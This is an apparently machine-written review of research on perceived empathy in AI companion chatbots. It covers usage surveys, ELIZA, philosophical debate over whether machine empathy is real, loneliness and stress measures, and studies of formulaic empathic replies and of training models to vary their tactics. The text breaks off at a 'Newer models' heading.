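# Perceived Empathy in AI Companion Chatbots: Scripted Replies, Feeling Understood and Effects on Loneliness and Stress

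## What empathy means when the supporter is a chatbot

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a program that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many people also seek these from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The assistants and most companion apps now run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and compose a new reply to each message. When a user describes a bad day, the chatbot will usually answer as a kind friend might, saying that the day sounds exhausting and that anyone would feel hurt. Research on such replies centres on perceived empathy, which is how empathic a reader or user judges a reply or its source to be, regardless of what the source feels.

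A chatbot's reply can sound empathic but leave the user feeling misunderstood. Even a user who feels understood may be just as lonely or stressed a month later. How empathic a reply sounds, whether the user feels understood, and whether their loneliness or stress changes therefore need separate measures, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

### How many people use chatbots for support

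*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults, a census-representative sample, conducted before a trial in the UK. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and products designed for companionship for only 5%. Younger people were more likely to have used AI in this way, and heavy users of AI in general were about eleven times more likely.

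The American figure is close. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with LLMs. About a third of them, or roughly one adult internet user in eleven, consider the bot a friend. The pool of possible users is still growing. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

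Figures for young people are higher and vary more. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). (About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship.) For US teenagers, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% regularly used AI as a conversation partner, while Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companionship use as high as 70%. Much of this variation probably comes from how the questions were worded, since trying something, doing it regularly and "having a companion" are different things.

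More Americans think chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than think they help, according to a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

### Empathy in the supporter, and empathy as the recipient sees it

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts, as *Empathy at the Gates* describes. The affective part is sharing another person's feelings. The cognitive part is taking their perspective to work out what they think or feel. The motivational part is concern, an emotional response that makes one want to help. If a man tells three friends that he has lost his job, one might feel upset too, another might realise that the man dreads telling his parents more than losing the income, and the third might call the next morning to ask whether he has slept.

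These parts do not always occur together. Someone may read other people accurately and not care about them at all. Sharing a feeling does not always lead to helping, either. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* cites evidence that people who take on another's distress sometimes avoid the sufferer to escape that distress. Researchers also disagree about what the word "empathy" covers. Some prominent critics of empathy use it only for shared feeling and treat compassion as a separate process, so two writers can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it has empathy.

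Human empathy also involves a choice. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* describes how a person first notices an opportunity to empathise and then decides whether to take it. A friend who stays on the phone for an hour has chosen that over other things. A chatbot answers every message, so nobody can infer such a choice from its reply.

All of this describes what goes on in the supporter, which the recipient cannot see and has to judge from the words, the timing and a belief about who is writing. Studies of perceived empathy therefore measure how empathetic the supporter seems. Festor and colleagues had people read relationship advice and rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with one statement for each part of empathy. The cognitive statement was "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". The affective statement was that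 the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations, and the motivational statement was that the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically. Because the statements are about how the author seems, a text can get the highest rating for shared feeling with no feeling behind it. Philosophers dispute whether such empathy could ever be genuine, but the meaning of the rating doesn't depend on the answer.

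Festor's raters were also reading advice meant for somebody else. The person who asked for help experiences something closer to feeling heard, the sense that someone has attended to, understood and accepted what one said. *AI can help people feel heard* describes it as perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) give the most careful definition in *Feeling heard*, which has five components. Speakers must feel free to say what they want (voice), perceive attention, empathy and respect in the listener, and sense that the two of them understand each other (common ground).

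Roos and colleagues measure feeling heard with an eight-item questionnaire, each item rated from 1 to 5. The central item is "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)". In a survey of 194 Dutch adults, answers about the five components of feeling heard were so closely correlated that the researchers treat it as a single thing. Feeling heard depends on how the speaker perceives and interprets the listener's behaviour, so in principle a program could produce it.

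In the same survey, Roos and colleagues asked people to recall an online conversation and explain why they had felt heard or not. Almost half of those who had felt heard mentioned effort, meaning that the other person acted, promised to act or gave a useful answer. One participant who had not felt heard complained of "some sort of standard answer". The final questionnaire has no item about effort, so a supporter could score well on it without helping to solve the problem. *Feeling Heard*, which collected people's stories about being listened to at work, reports a similar result. Attentive behaviour was typically not enough, and speakers felt heard when the listener made a reasonable attempt to meet their needs. These findings concern conversations between people and may not carry over to chatbots, from which users may expect less, but they do suggest where a warm, unspecific reply would fail.

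### Where the words come from

The first chatbot made some users feel understood using only simple rules. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has decomposition rules, which split the sentence into pieces, and reassembly rules, which combine some of the pieces with a stock phrase.

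Suppose a user types "I am worried about my exam, and my flatmate has stopped speaking to me" to ELIZA, and "I" is the highest-ranking keyword in the script. Once the program has found "I", it deletes everything after the comma, because it transforms only a single phrase or sentence. A decomposition rule then matches "I am" and isolates "worried about my exam". The program changes "my" to "your", puts the stock phrase "How long have you been" in front, and prints "How long have you been worried about your exam". The reply seems to show interest, but it leaves out the flatmate, who may have been the real trouble. The program would treat any other words after "I am" the same way, so "I am glorfed" would produce "How long have you been glorfed".

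When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark without content, such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user said earlier. Returning to an earlier statement can look like memory, or even insight. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there.

Weizenbaum called ELIZA's set of keywords and rules a script. It was a separate file that anyone could replace, and he mentions scripts in Welsh and German. The famous one imitated a psychotherapist. Someone who tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum was clear that the speaker supplies this assumption, and he thought it maintained the speaker's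 "sense of being heard and understood". In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report getting the original code running again in December 2024. The code was about 2,600 lines long, including its supporting functions, and could still carry on complete conversations.

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit simple programs with understanding or feeling. It can persist even when people fully understand how the program works. Weizenbaum's own secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private, and he took such reactions as evidence of delusion. But the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions the program would handle badly, which looks more like cooperation than being fooled. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later objected that her father had missed the need behind the secretary's request.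 In Miriam's view, the secretary wanted an outlet for her feelings and was willing to use what was available.

A rule-based support app is simpler than ELIZA in one respect, because it picks its replies from sentences that someone wrote in advance instead of rearranging the user's words. The user taps a button marked "anxious", or types something that the software sorts under that heading, and the app sends the message filed there, perhaps followed by a breathing exercise. A clinician can check every line before any user sees it, which is an advantage with people in distress. But a student afraid of an exam and a woman waiting for a biopsy result may receive the same paragraph. Such a paragraph is a canned reply, a fixed or near-fixed message that goes to many users whatever the details of their situation.

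An LLM builds a reply piece by piece rather than choosing from such a list. At each step it estimates what would plausibly come next given the whole conversation so far, so its answer can take in the exam, the flatmate and the biopsy. Its manner comes largely from a later stage of training, in which developers show people several possible replies to a message, ask which is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. A rater can record liking a warm opening line, but the rating doesn't measure whether the same line grates at the fiftieth reading or whether the user slept any better.

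"Scripted" can mean several things. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes an ELIZA script as a ranked list of templates with rules for turning what the user typed into a reply. In a rule-based app, the script is a set of finished lines. Generated replies can be worded differently every time and still follow a habitual order, such as validating the feeling, then paraphrasing, then giving advice. A company may also set its LLM to send a fixed safety message when a conversation touches on certain subjects.

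### Measuring loneliness and stress

Researchers mostly use self-report questionnaires to measure whether a chatbot's support changes users' loneliness or stress. The usual one for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The current full version has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" People answer each on a four-point scale from "never" to "always", for a total between 20 and 80. A three-question version suits large surveys. On the Perceived Stress Scale, people rate how often in the last month they have felt, for example, unable to control the important things in life.

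Studies often report changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far scores in a group typically lie from the average. If loneliness scores have an SD of about 10 points, a fall of 2 points is 0.2 SD, a change few people would notice in themselves.

A mood rating measures change over a much shorter period. The user moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how lonely or tense they feel, chats for 15 minutes, and moves the slider again. If the rating falls from 70 to 55, the user may really feel better, but the chatbot may have contributed little, because people tend to seek comfort when they feel worst and bad moments often pass by themselves. Some users will also guess what the researcher hopes to see, which may affect their ratings. To show that the chat caused the change, researchers need a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance either to chat or to spend the same 15 minutes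 on something else.

The slider and the questionnaire also measure different things. The slider records how lonely a user feels that evening, while the UCLA scale measures a lasting lack of companionship, which depends a good deal on who is in the user's life. A user could record a 15-point drop after every evening's chat for a month and still give the same answers on the UCLA scale as at the start, without either measurement being wrong.

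## Whether empathy without feeling can be real

Most people who argue about chatbot empathy accept that the software can write convincing sympathy and assume that it feels nothing. They disagree about how much the lack of feeling matters. Some arguments are about what empathy is, some about what a recipient can infer about the sender from an empathic reply, and some about how the reply affects the recipient. An argument that succeeds on one of these questions may be irrelevant to the others.

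### Why a machine might be unable to empathise

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is impossible, immoral or both, at least in medicine. By clinical empathy they mean imagining, with one's own emotions as a guide, what a particular moment feels like to a patient, such as the moment of hearing a cancer diagnosis. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

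1. To empathise is to imagine how this person feels in this situation, and one's own emotional response to the person guides the imagining.
2. An AI system has no such response. It can only represent a hypothetical patient and infer, by some rule, what the actual one probably feels.
3. Inference of that kind is not empathy.
4. So an AI system cannot empathise, and better design or more computing power will not change that.

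The third premise needs the most defence, and they take that defence from Wittgenstein. Someone who says "My head aches" has not checked the evidence first. The remark is more like a wince than a report. If people do not learn about their own feelings by observing themselves, they cannot understand someone else by comparing that person's face with those observations. On this account, empathy begins with an emotional response, which then prompts the imagining.

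This may well describe how people usually empathise, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of empathy. Suppose a doctor who feels little for a patient works out, from what the patient avoids mentioning, that she is afraid of dying in hospital. The doctor has understood something important about her. Montemayor and colleagues would call this cognitive empathy, and they accept that AI may be quite good at it. So part of the dispute is about which capacity should be called simply "empathy".

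Surprisingly, their argument does not depend on consciousness. They hold that empathy requires no special inner experience in the giver, only attention that follows the other person's emotional shifts and comes from a wish to help. Because AI has no such wish, they say, it can only "care" for people by accident. "Accident" seems the wrong word, since a smoke alarm has no wish to help either, yet it doesn't wake people by accident. They could answer that caring, unlike waking people up, requires the carer itself to have the intention, but that is again a claim about what caring is.

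O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026), in *Processed Empathy*, argue that the obstacle is instead biological. Living things can be hurt and can die, and on this view genuine care comes from that shared vulnerability, so "An entity that cannot die cannot care". They borrow the analogy of a simulated rainstorm, in which a computer can calculate the humidity and pressure perfectly but never get wet. The analogy works well for feeling, since calculating someone's sadness is not being sad. It works less well for comfort, because a simulated storm produces no real water, while a chatbot produces real sentences that a real person reads.

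Montemayor and colleagues also argue that empathy improves medical care. Patients give a fuller history to doctors who seem emotionally attuned to them. They fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, but are more likely to trust a doctor and follow the advice if they think the doctor is genuinely worried about them. People with cancer cope better with the diagnosis if they sensed empathy when they heard it. As the paper acknowledges, all three findings depend on what the patient perceives, so they do not show that the doctor must feel anything. They suggest, though, that the patient must believe someone is paying attention and worrying, which may be hard for a patient who knows that the supporter is a machine.

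### Empathy as a costly signal

The psychologist Anat Perry starts from the recipient's side. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two reasons why people might value a reply less on learning that AI wrote it. One is that they can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The other is that the reply cost nothing. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, a paper that Perry co-wrote, spell out the second reason:

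1. Empathy costs people time, thought and emotional effort, all of which are limited.
2. People therefore ration it, and tend to favour those close to them.
3. Receiving it tells the recipient that they matter to the giver.
4. A chatbot's reply is essentially free, and the chatbot would respond as warmly to anyone else.
5. So its empathy cannot tell the recipient that they matter.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (Perry, 2026) adds that empathy changes what people expect of a relationship. If a colleague stays late to talk after someone's bad performance review, that person learns something about whom to call next time. A chatbot's sympathy carries less of this information, and so does a friend's message if the friend had AI write or edit it. The conference abstract *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much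 effort storytellers and responders put in. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported.

The argument about effort concerns what empathy signals, and it hardly depends on whether the sender feels anything. A brother who drove two hours out of duty would send a strong signal even if he felt nothing, while a machine that could hold a million conversations at once would not be singling anyone out, even if it felt sorrow.

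Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, offer several replies to Perry. They point out that the value of empathy cannot rest entirely on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine. Attitudes also change. In one experiment they cite, people who were told that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic than those told it had a manipulative motive or no motive. This shows that perceived empathy is easy to shift, but not that the new perception is correct, and a company could shift it in the same way by advertising.

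Tagesson and Stenseke also doubt that empathy must be scarce to be valuable. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke think the people hugged would not have valued the hug less if they had learned of this belief. That is plausible, but a hug still takes time and some courage, whatever the hugger believes about empathy.

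Their most interesting suggestion is a personalised AI that treats one user as more important than anybody else. This would answer the complaint that a chatbot responds alike to everyone, but the AI would become devoted to whoever opened the account, and the company could sell the same devotion to millions. Parents would also have loved whichever child they had, and people don't think less of them for it. But raising a child takes great effort and sacrifice, which suggests that these matter more to the signal than being specially chosen. Similarly, a therapist listens to whoever has booked the hour, and clients can still value the effort.

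### A partner that needs nothing

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compare chatbots with what more than 50 years of research has found about close relationships. They accept that a person and a chatbot can influence each other and talk often about many things, and that the person can find the chatbot responsive and feel connected to it. But some of the benefits of a close relationship come from negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. Because a chatbot has no needs of its own, it makes only superficial requests and cannot provide those benefits. It may also reinforce undesirable behaviour.

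The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* says that real friends warn and scold us, and have "tiresome needs" that they expect us to meet. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, raise the possibility that people who get the rewards of a relationship without the work will socialise less with each other, but they present this as a question to investigate.

O'Driscoll and Dechant cite research suggesting that some users feel their companion depends on them, for instance because they have spent time teaching it. A developer could strengthen that impression by having the companion ask for more. The user might then practise patience and compromise, but in response to a need that the developer invented.

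Reciprocity also matters less in some kinds of support than in others. People who call a crisis line, for example, don't expect the volunteer to talk about their own life. The argument is therefore weak against a chatbot that comforts someone for an evening, but much stronger against one that replaces a friend or partner.

### The case for empathy that only sounds real

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, decline to debate whether AI can be empathic. They had disagreed about what empathy is and whether it is a good thing, but they agree that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling understood and cared for, regardless of what produces them. Since AI can produce such expressions very well, they argue, it could make people's lives better even if it has no empathy at all.

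They add that AI may avoid some human failings. People grow tired of empathising, tend to avoid it with strangers, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and sometimes treat others unfairly to help the person they feel for. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts modelled on classic empathy experiments, they saw none of these tendencies. They tested only one system, informally, around the end of 2023, so this is weak evidence that chatbots in general are impartial. The claim about tiredness is safer, since software doesn't get tired.

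Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots with fiction to explain how people could benefit from empathy they know to be simulated. Viewers become deeply involved with a television character without believing that the character exists. But while viewers may care about the character, they don't usually feel that the character cares about them, so the comparison doesn't explain why people feel cared for by a chatbot. Unlike a television character, a chatbot answers the person directly, which may be enough to produce that feeling, though experiments would need to test this.

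They also cite evidence that people often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged. This seems to conflict with the claim that patients open up when they sense that a doctor is emotionally attuned to them. Both may be true, since someone might more readily tell a machine something shameful, but tell an attentive doctor about a fear they had barely noticed.

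Inzlicht and colleagues treat Perry's objection, that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them, as an open empirical question. A supporter that never tires could also make ordinary friends seem cold, and one that always sympathises could encourage a user who is treating someone badly. Their argument is about what empathy does for the recipient, so it depends on evidence about recipients.

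### Understanding a situation without sharing the feeling

An intermediate view is that a model can understand what someone is going through without feeling any of it. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to recognise emotions well, but deny that it shares them or has genuine concern. In Nautilus, Perry allows slightly more, saying that a chatbot can express concern by signalling that it wants to relieve someone's pain, but cannot share the feeling.

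How much AI's lack of feeling matters depends on how empathy is defined. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, argues that requiring feeling is a stricter standard than health care usually applies. Empathy there usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. Montemayor and colleagues, also writing about health care, define empathy in nearly the opposite way. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) bases the standard on how the AI is used. A care assistant may only need to help, but in mental health therapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness, it may be essential that the patient feels truly cared for.

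Montemayor and colleagues worry about building machines that, like psychopaths, can read other people very well and feel no remorse. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn draws the same comparison in The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*. The comparison is a fair warning about manipulation, but a psychopath has selfish aims, while the aims to worry about with a chatbot are mostly those of the company that trains it.

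The middle position has a practical advantage, because outsiders can check whether a reply shows understanding. The man who lost his job dreads telling his parents, and "That sounds really hard" doesn't address that dread. It would be a poor reply even from a friend who cared deeply about him. A chatbot that replies vaguely therefore fails at understanding, the one part of empathy that almost everyone in this debate agrees a machine can have.

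### Whether "I'm so sorry" is a lie

Rubin and colleagues call a chatbot's reply "untruthful" if it seems to share an emotion, and Perry says in Nautilus that a chatbot claiming to feel someone's pain is "just faking it". But a false sentence deceives only if someone is likely to believe it. "I'm so sorry" is partly a formula, like the printed message in a sympathy card. Nobody believes the message expresses the printer's grief, though a person did choose the card. "I know exactly how you feel" is a claim about experience, which is false when it comes from a system without feelings, while "I'm here for you" is close to a promise.

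Knowing that the supporter is a machine protects a user from some of this. Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without telling people that it is AI. In their trials, ChatGPT used words that suggested shared feeling but also said it could not share feelings as humans do. They wonder how much such disclaimers matter. The ELIZA effect suggests that people can respond emotionally to a machine even when they know it is one. That response doesn't mean they have been deceived, just as people who cry at a film still know it is a film.

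The implied promise of continued company is harder to excuse, because a user can know that a chatbot is software and still expect it to be there tomorrow. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) gave the same messages to two versions of GPT-5.2, one instructed to be warm and the other to be neutral. In one message, a user who had not slept for days and thought everyone would be better off without them asked the chatbot to stay. The warm version offered to stay in the conversation but said plainly that it was no substitute for urgent human support. Branch and Covaci object that the offer implies company that the system cannot provide after the session ends.

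In another message, a user says that the chatbot sounds like their daughter and asks whether it is really there. The warm version answers that it isn't the daughter, but again offers to stay. Someone with dementia might be comforted by the warmth without retaining the correction. Branch and Covaci did not test either reply on users, so these worries rest on reasoning alone. Montemayor and colleagues share the worry about dementia, and consider deceiving these patients a serious failure of respect even if it makes them feel less lonely.

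Montemayor and colleagues are more permissive about competent adults who know what they are using. They compare such a system to a smart journal that gives people feedback on their emotions, which may be useful. They object to calling it empathy, because health systems short of money might use the word to justify fewer hours of human care. Their position seems about right for individual replies too. "I'm so sorry" is hardly a lie to an adult who understands the system, but a claim to have felt the same grief is false even if the user sees through it.

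### What each position predicts

Researchers can test these positions by showing people identical words and telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. People should value the words less under the AI label if the signal matters, and equally under both labels if only the words matter. The middle position predicts a lower value mainly for replies that claim shared feeling or concern, and little change for those that show understanding. Harvard's D3 Institute describes this pattern in one such experiment.

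If people rated a reply lower when it was labelled as AI, that would not show why the label matters. Readers can take the label to mean both that the writer feels nothing and that the reply took no effort. Varying how much effort human writers make helps to separate these explanations, since Perry's argument implies that a message someone dashed off should also lose value. Tagesson and Stenseke would expect any drop in ratings to shrink as attitudes change and the systems improve.

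Ratings cannot test the definition of empathy that Montemayor and colleagues defend, because a reply could fool every reader and still not be empathy. Their clinical claim, however, implies that patients who know they are talking to a machine should not get the same benefits as patients with an attentive doctor. Smith and colleagues' argument implies little about a single reply, and any harm from one-sided relationships would take months to appear. Inzlicht and colleagues could be right even if people rate replies lower when they are labelled as AI, provided that the person who gets the reply, and knows where it came from, is still better off than with whatever support they would otherwise have had.

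## Text analysis: how formulaic chatbot empathy is

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied how often LLMs follow a habitual order when they offer sympathy. They recorded what each phrase in a supportive reply did for the person asking for support, rather than how it was worded. They compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, all responding to Reddit posts about trouble with partners, families, jobs or mental health.

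### Ten empathic tactics

The researchers settled on ten "tactics", their term for the things a phrase can do. The letters in the table stand for the seven tactics that appear in their template.

| Tactic | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation (V) | Treats the feeling as normal or justified | "You're not overreacting" |
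| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates what the person said or seems to feel | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises the person's strength or ability | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "That was out of your control" |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information (I) | States a fact or points to a resource | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
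| Questioning | Asks about the person's feelings or situation | "How are you feeling?" |
| Assistance | Offers the supporter's own help | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Self-disclosure | Describes a similar experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" |

Each phrase is labelled with one tactic, so a sentence can contain two. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. Neighbouring phrases with the same tactic are counted once, so five suggestions in a row count as one piece of advice. Each reply becomes a short string of letters.

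In the first of two studies, 27 paid writers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. People coded these by hand. The second study used 1,000 Reddit posts, their top-voted comments, and replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded these. When tested on the first study's replies, its coding matched the hand coding fairly well, but it was poor at spotting reappraisal.

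### The template and how to read it

A template here is a recurring order of tactics. Gueorguieva and colleagues write it as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. The opening of the template is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The caret means the match must begin at the start of the reply. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them. A question mark means the item before it may appear once or not at all, and a plus sign means it appears one or more times. The pattern therefore describes a reply that may open with an emotional expression, then paraphrases and validates in any order and with any amount of repetition. It may then add one emotional expression or a word of encouragement before moving on to advice, information and more paraphrasing.

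Suppose a chatbot answers the student with the exam and the silent flatmate like this: "I'm so sorry. You're facing an exam and a flatmate who won't speak to you. Anyone would feel worn out. You'll get through this. Try revising in the library this week. Most people concentrate better somewhere quiet." The six sentences are, in order, emotional expression (X), paraphrasing (P), validation (V), empowerment (E), advice (A) and information (I), which gives XPVEAI. `X?` matches the X. `[PV]+` matches P and V and stops at E, which isn't in its brackets. `[XE]?` matches the E, and `[AIP]+` matches the last two letters, so the pattern covers the whole reply. If the chatbot added "It isn't your fault that he's gone quiet", a reappraisal, the pattern would still fit but would cover only six of the seven letters.

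Suppose a friend answers, "Ugh, mine did that to me in second year. What did you two fall out over?" The pattern allows the emotional expression ("Ugh"), but the reply doesn't fit because self-disclosure comes next instead of P or V.

The full template continues with `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, so reassurance and practical content keep alternating. A shorter reply also matches the template if it stops at the end of an earlier stage. The template covers 81% of one typical reply, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote for someone whose rage at a computer game had led to self-harm. The reply opens with "I'm really sorry to hear that", restates the problem, calls passion for a game understandable, and then gives six numbered tips, from taking regular breaks to seeing a therapist.

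| Writers | Replies that fit the opening | Replies that fit the full template |
|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 88–92% | 83–90% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 62–88% | 60–83% |

When a model's reply fits the full template, the template covers between 81% and 92% of the reply on average. The researchers built the template from the first set of replies, so it was bound to fit them well. The second set is a fairer test, and the template fits it less well, mostly because Qwen's fit dropped from 90% to 60% between versions.

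### What sets the models apart from people

The template is loose enough to allow seven of the ten tactics, in many possible orders. It mainly excludes replies that start with something other than sympathy, restatement or reassurance, and replies that soon ask a question, offer help or tell a story about the supporter. Models rarely wrote such replies. In the first study, questions and offers of help each appeared in at most 11% of any model's replies. No model described a similar experience of its own, while 17% of the paid writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did.

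Some of this sameness is a by-product of honesty. A chatbot that told the student "that happened to me too" would break the template, but the sentence would be false. Honesty does not explain the lack of questions, because a chatbot can ask them without claiming anything false.

A single model reply used about as many different tactics as a human one. The models averaged between 5.1 and 5.5 per reply and the paid writers 5.5. The formula shows only when someone compares many replies, which may be why readers did not object to it. In a separate test, 500 people rated the replies from the first study for empathy without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, the models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 and the paid writers 3.71, in line with most earlier studies. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the template explains the models' success, but they didn't vary it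 separately from the other distinguishing features of a model's writing, such as fluency.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The researchers told the models to act as a "peer supporter" and write 100 to 150 words, but told the paid writers to reply as a close friend, at any length. A close friend is more likely to offer help or bring up their own life. The two human groups also differ so much (40% against 6%) that neither represents people in general. Reddit commenters choose which posts to answer, often because they have been through the same thing, whereas the paid writers had to answer whatever they received. A few paid writers may have used AI, which would make human replies look more like the models' replies than they really are.

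I think the most serious problem is that the study compares one model with a group of 27 writers, which would be hard to fix with a larger sample. Perhaps each writer had a formula too, and the group looks varied only because the formulas differed. A lonely person usually confides in one or two friends, who also have their habits.

### Repetition within a conversation

Following one supporter through a conversation avoids this problem. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, using the same ten tactics. They measured what they call stickiness, the chance that a supporter who uses a tactic in one turn uses it again in their next.

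Suppose a chatbot uses validation and advice in its first turn, adds paraphrasing in its second, uses validation and a question in its third, and uses validation and advice in its fourth. Both tactics from the first turn recur in the second. Only validation recurs from the three tactics in the second turn, and only validation recurs from the two in the third. Four of the seven tactics that could recur in the next turn do so, giving a stickiness of 0.57.

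Real models scored almost as high, with stickiness between 0.50 and 0.56 in 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Human supporters in another 50 conversations scored 0.27. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns, and the tactics they overused were also the ones they repeated most. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave people and models almost the same score, so software that compares only the meaning of consecutive replies would miss the repetition.

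Part of the gap probably comes from length. A supporter who picked five of the ten tactics at random each turn would have a stickiness of 0.5, and one who picked two would score 0.2. The human supporters wrote about 21 words per turn and used about two tactics. Zhan and colleagues partly address this by also calculating how often a tactic appears when the previous turn did not contain it. Whether the previous turn contained the tactic made little difference for people but a large difference for models, which suggests that models repeat tactics more than their longer replies alone would explain.

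It is much less certain whether users mind the repetition. For 69 of the conversations, users had rated whether they would use the system again. Higher stickiness went with less willingness to return (ρ = −0.287, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfectly inverse ranking). This was the only significant result in eight tests, and it would no longer be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Even if the link is real, repetition may not have caused the reluctance to return. A user with an intractable problem might get the same advice three times and leave dissatisfied because nothing could have helped.

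### Training a model to vary its tactics

Zhan and colleagues also tried to train two small versions of Qwen3 to stop repeating the same tactics from turn to turn, using a method called MINT. At each point in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies. One program scores each candidate for the quality of its support, and another labels its tactics. A candidate earns extra reward if its mix of tactics differs from that of the supporter's previous turn. Training then makes replies like the higher-reward candidates more likely.

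To measure the difference, let P(k) be the share of tactic k in the previous turn and Q(k) its share in the candidate. The reward for novelty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, summed over the ten tactics:

D = Σ Q(k) × log[Q(k) / P(k)]

The researchers add 0.1 to each tactic's count so that no share is zero, and they cap D at 5. If the previous turn had two validating sentences and one of advice, a candidate with the same mix scores 0, while one with two questions and one paraphrase scores about 2.1. The quality score is needed because a model could otherwise get a high reward by changing the subject.

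Stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.42 on the larger model, although its replies contained as many different tactics as before, and stayed at 0.51 on the smaller one. Empathy scores, which another LLM assigned, rose by about 25% on average, but training for quality alone produced most of that gain. That training also raised stickiness to about 0.66, which suggests that rewarding good individual replies can make a model more repetitive. Rewarding variety within each reply backfired because the models crammed almost nine tactics into every turn and talked about themselves more.

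Prompting takes much less compute than training and did as well on variety. When the researchers listed the tactics from earlier turns in the prompt and asked for different ones, stickiness fell to 0.40 on both models, though empathy scores rose far less than with training.

No users talked to the trained models. Each reply continued a conversation that a human supporter had conducted up to that point, so the stickiness figures compare the model's reply with the supporter's last turn, not with a previous turn of its own. Varied tactics also don't guarantee varied wording. The smaller trained model uses the phrase "You're not alone in this" in all three sample conversations in the paper.

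### Newer models

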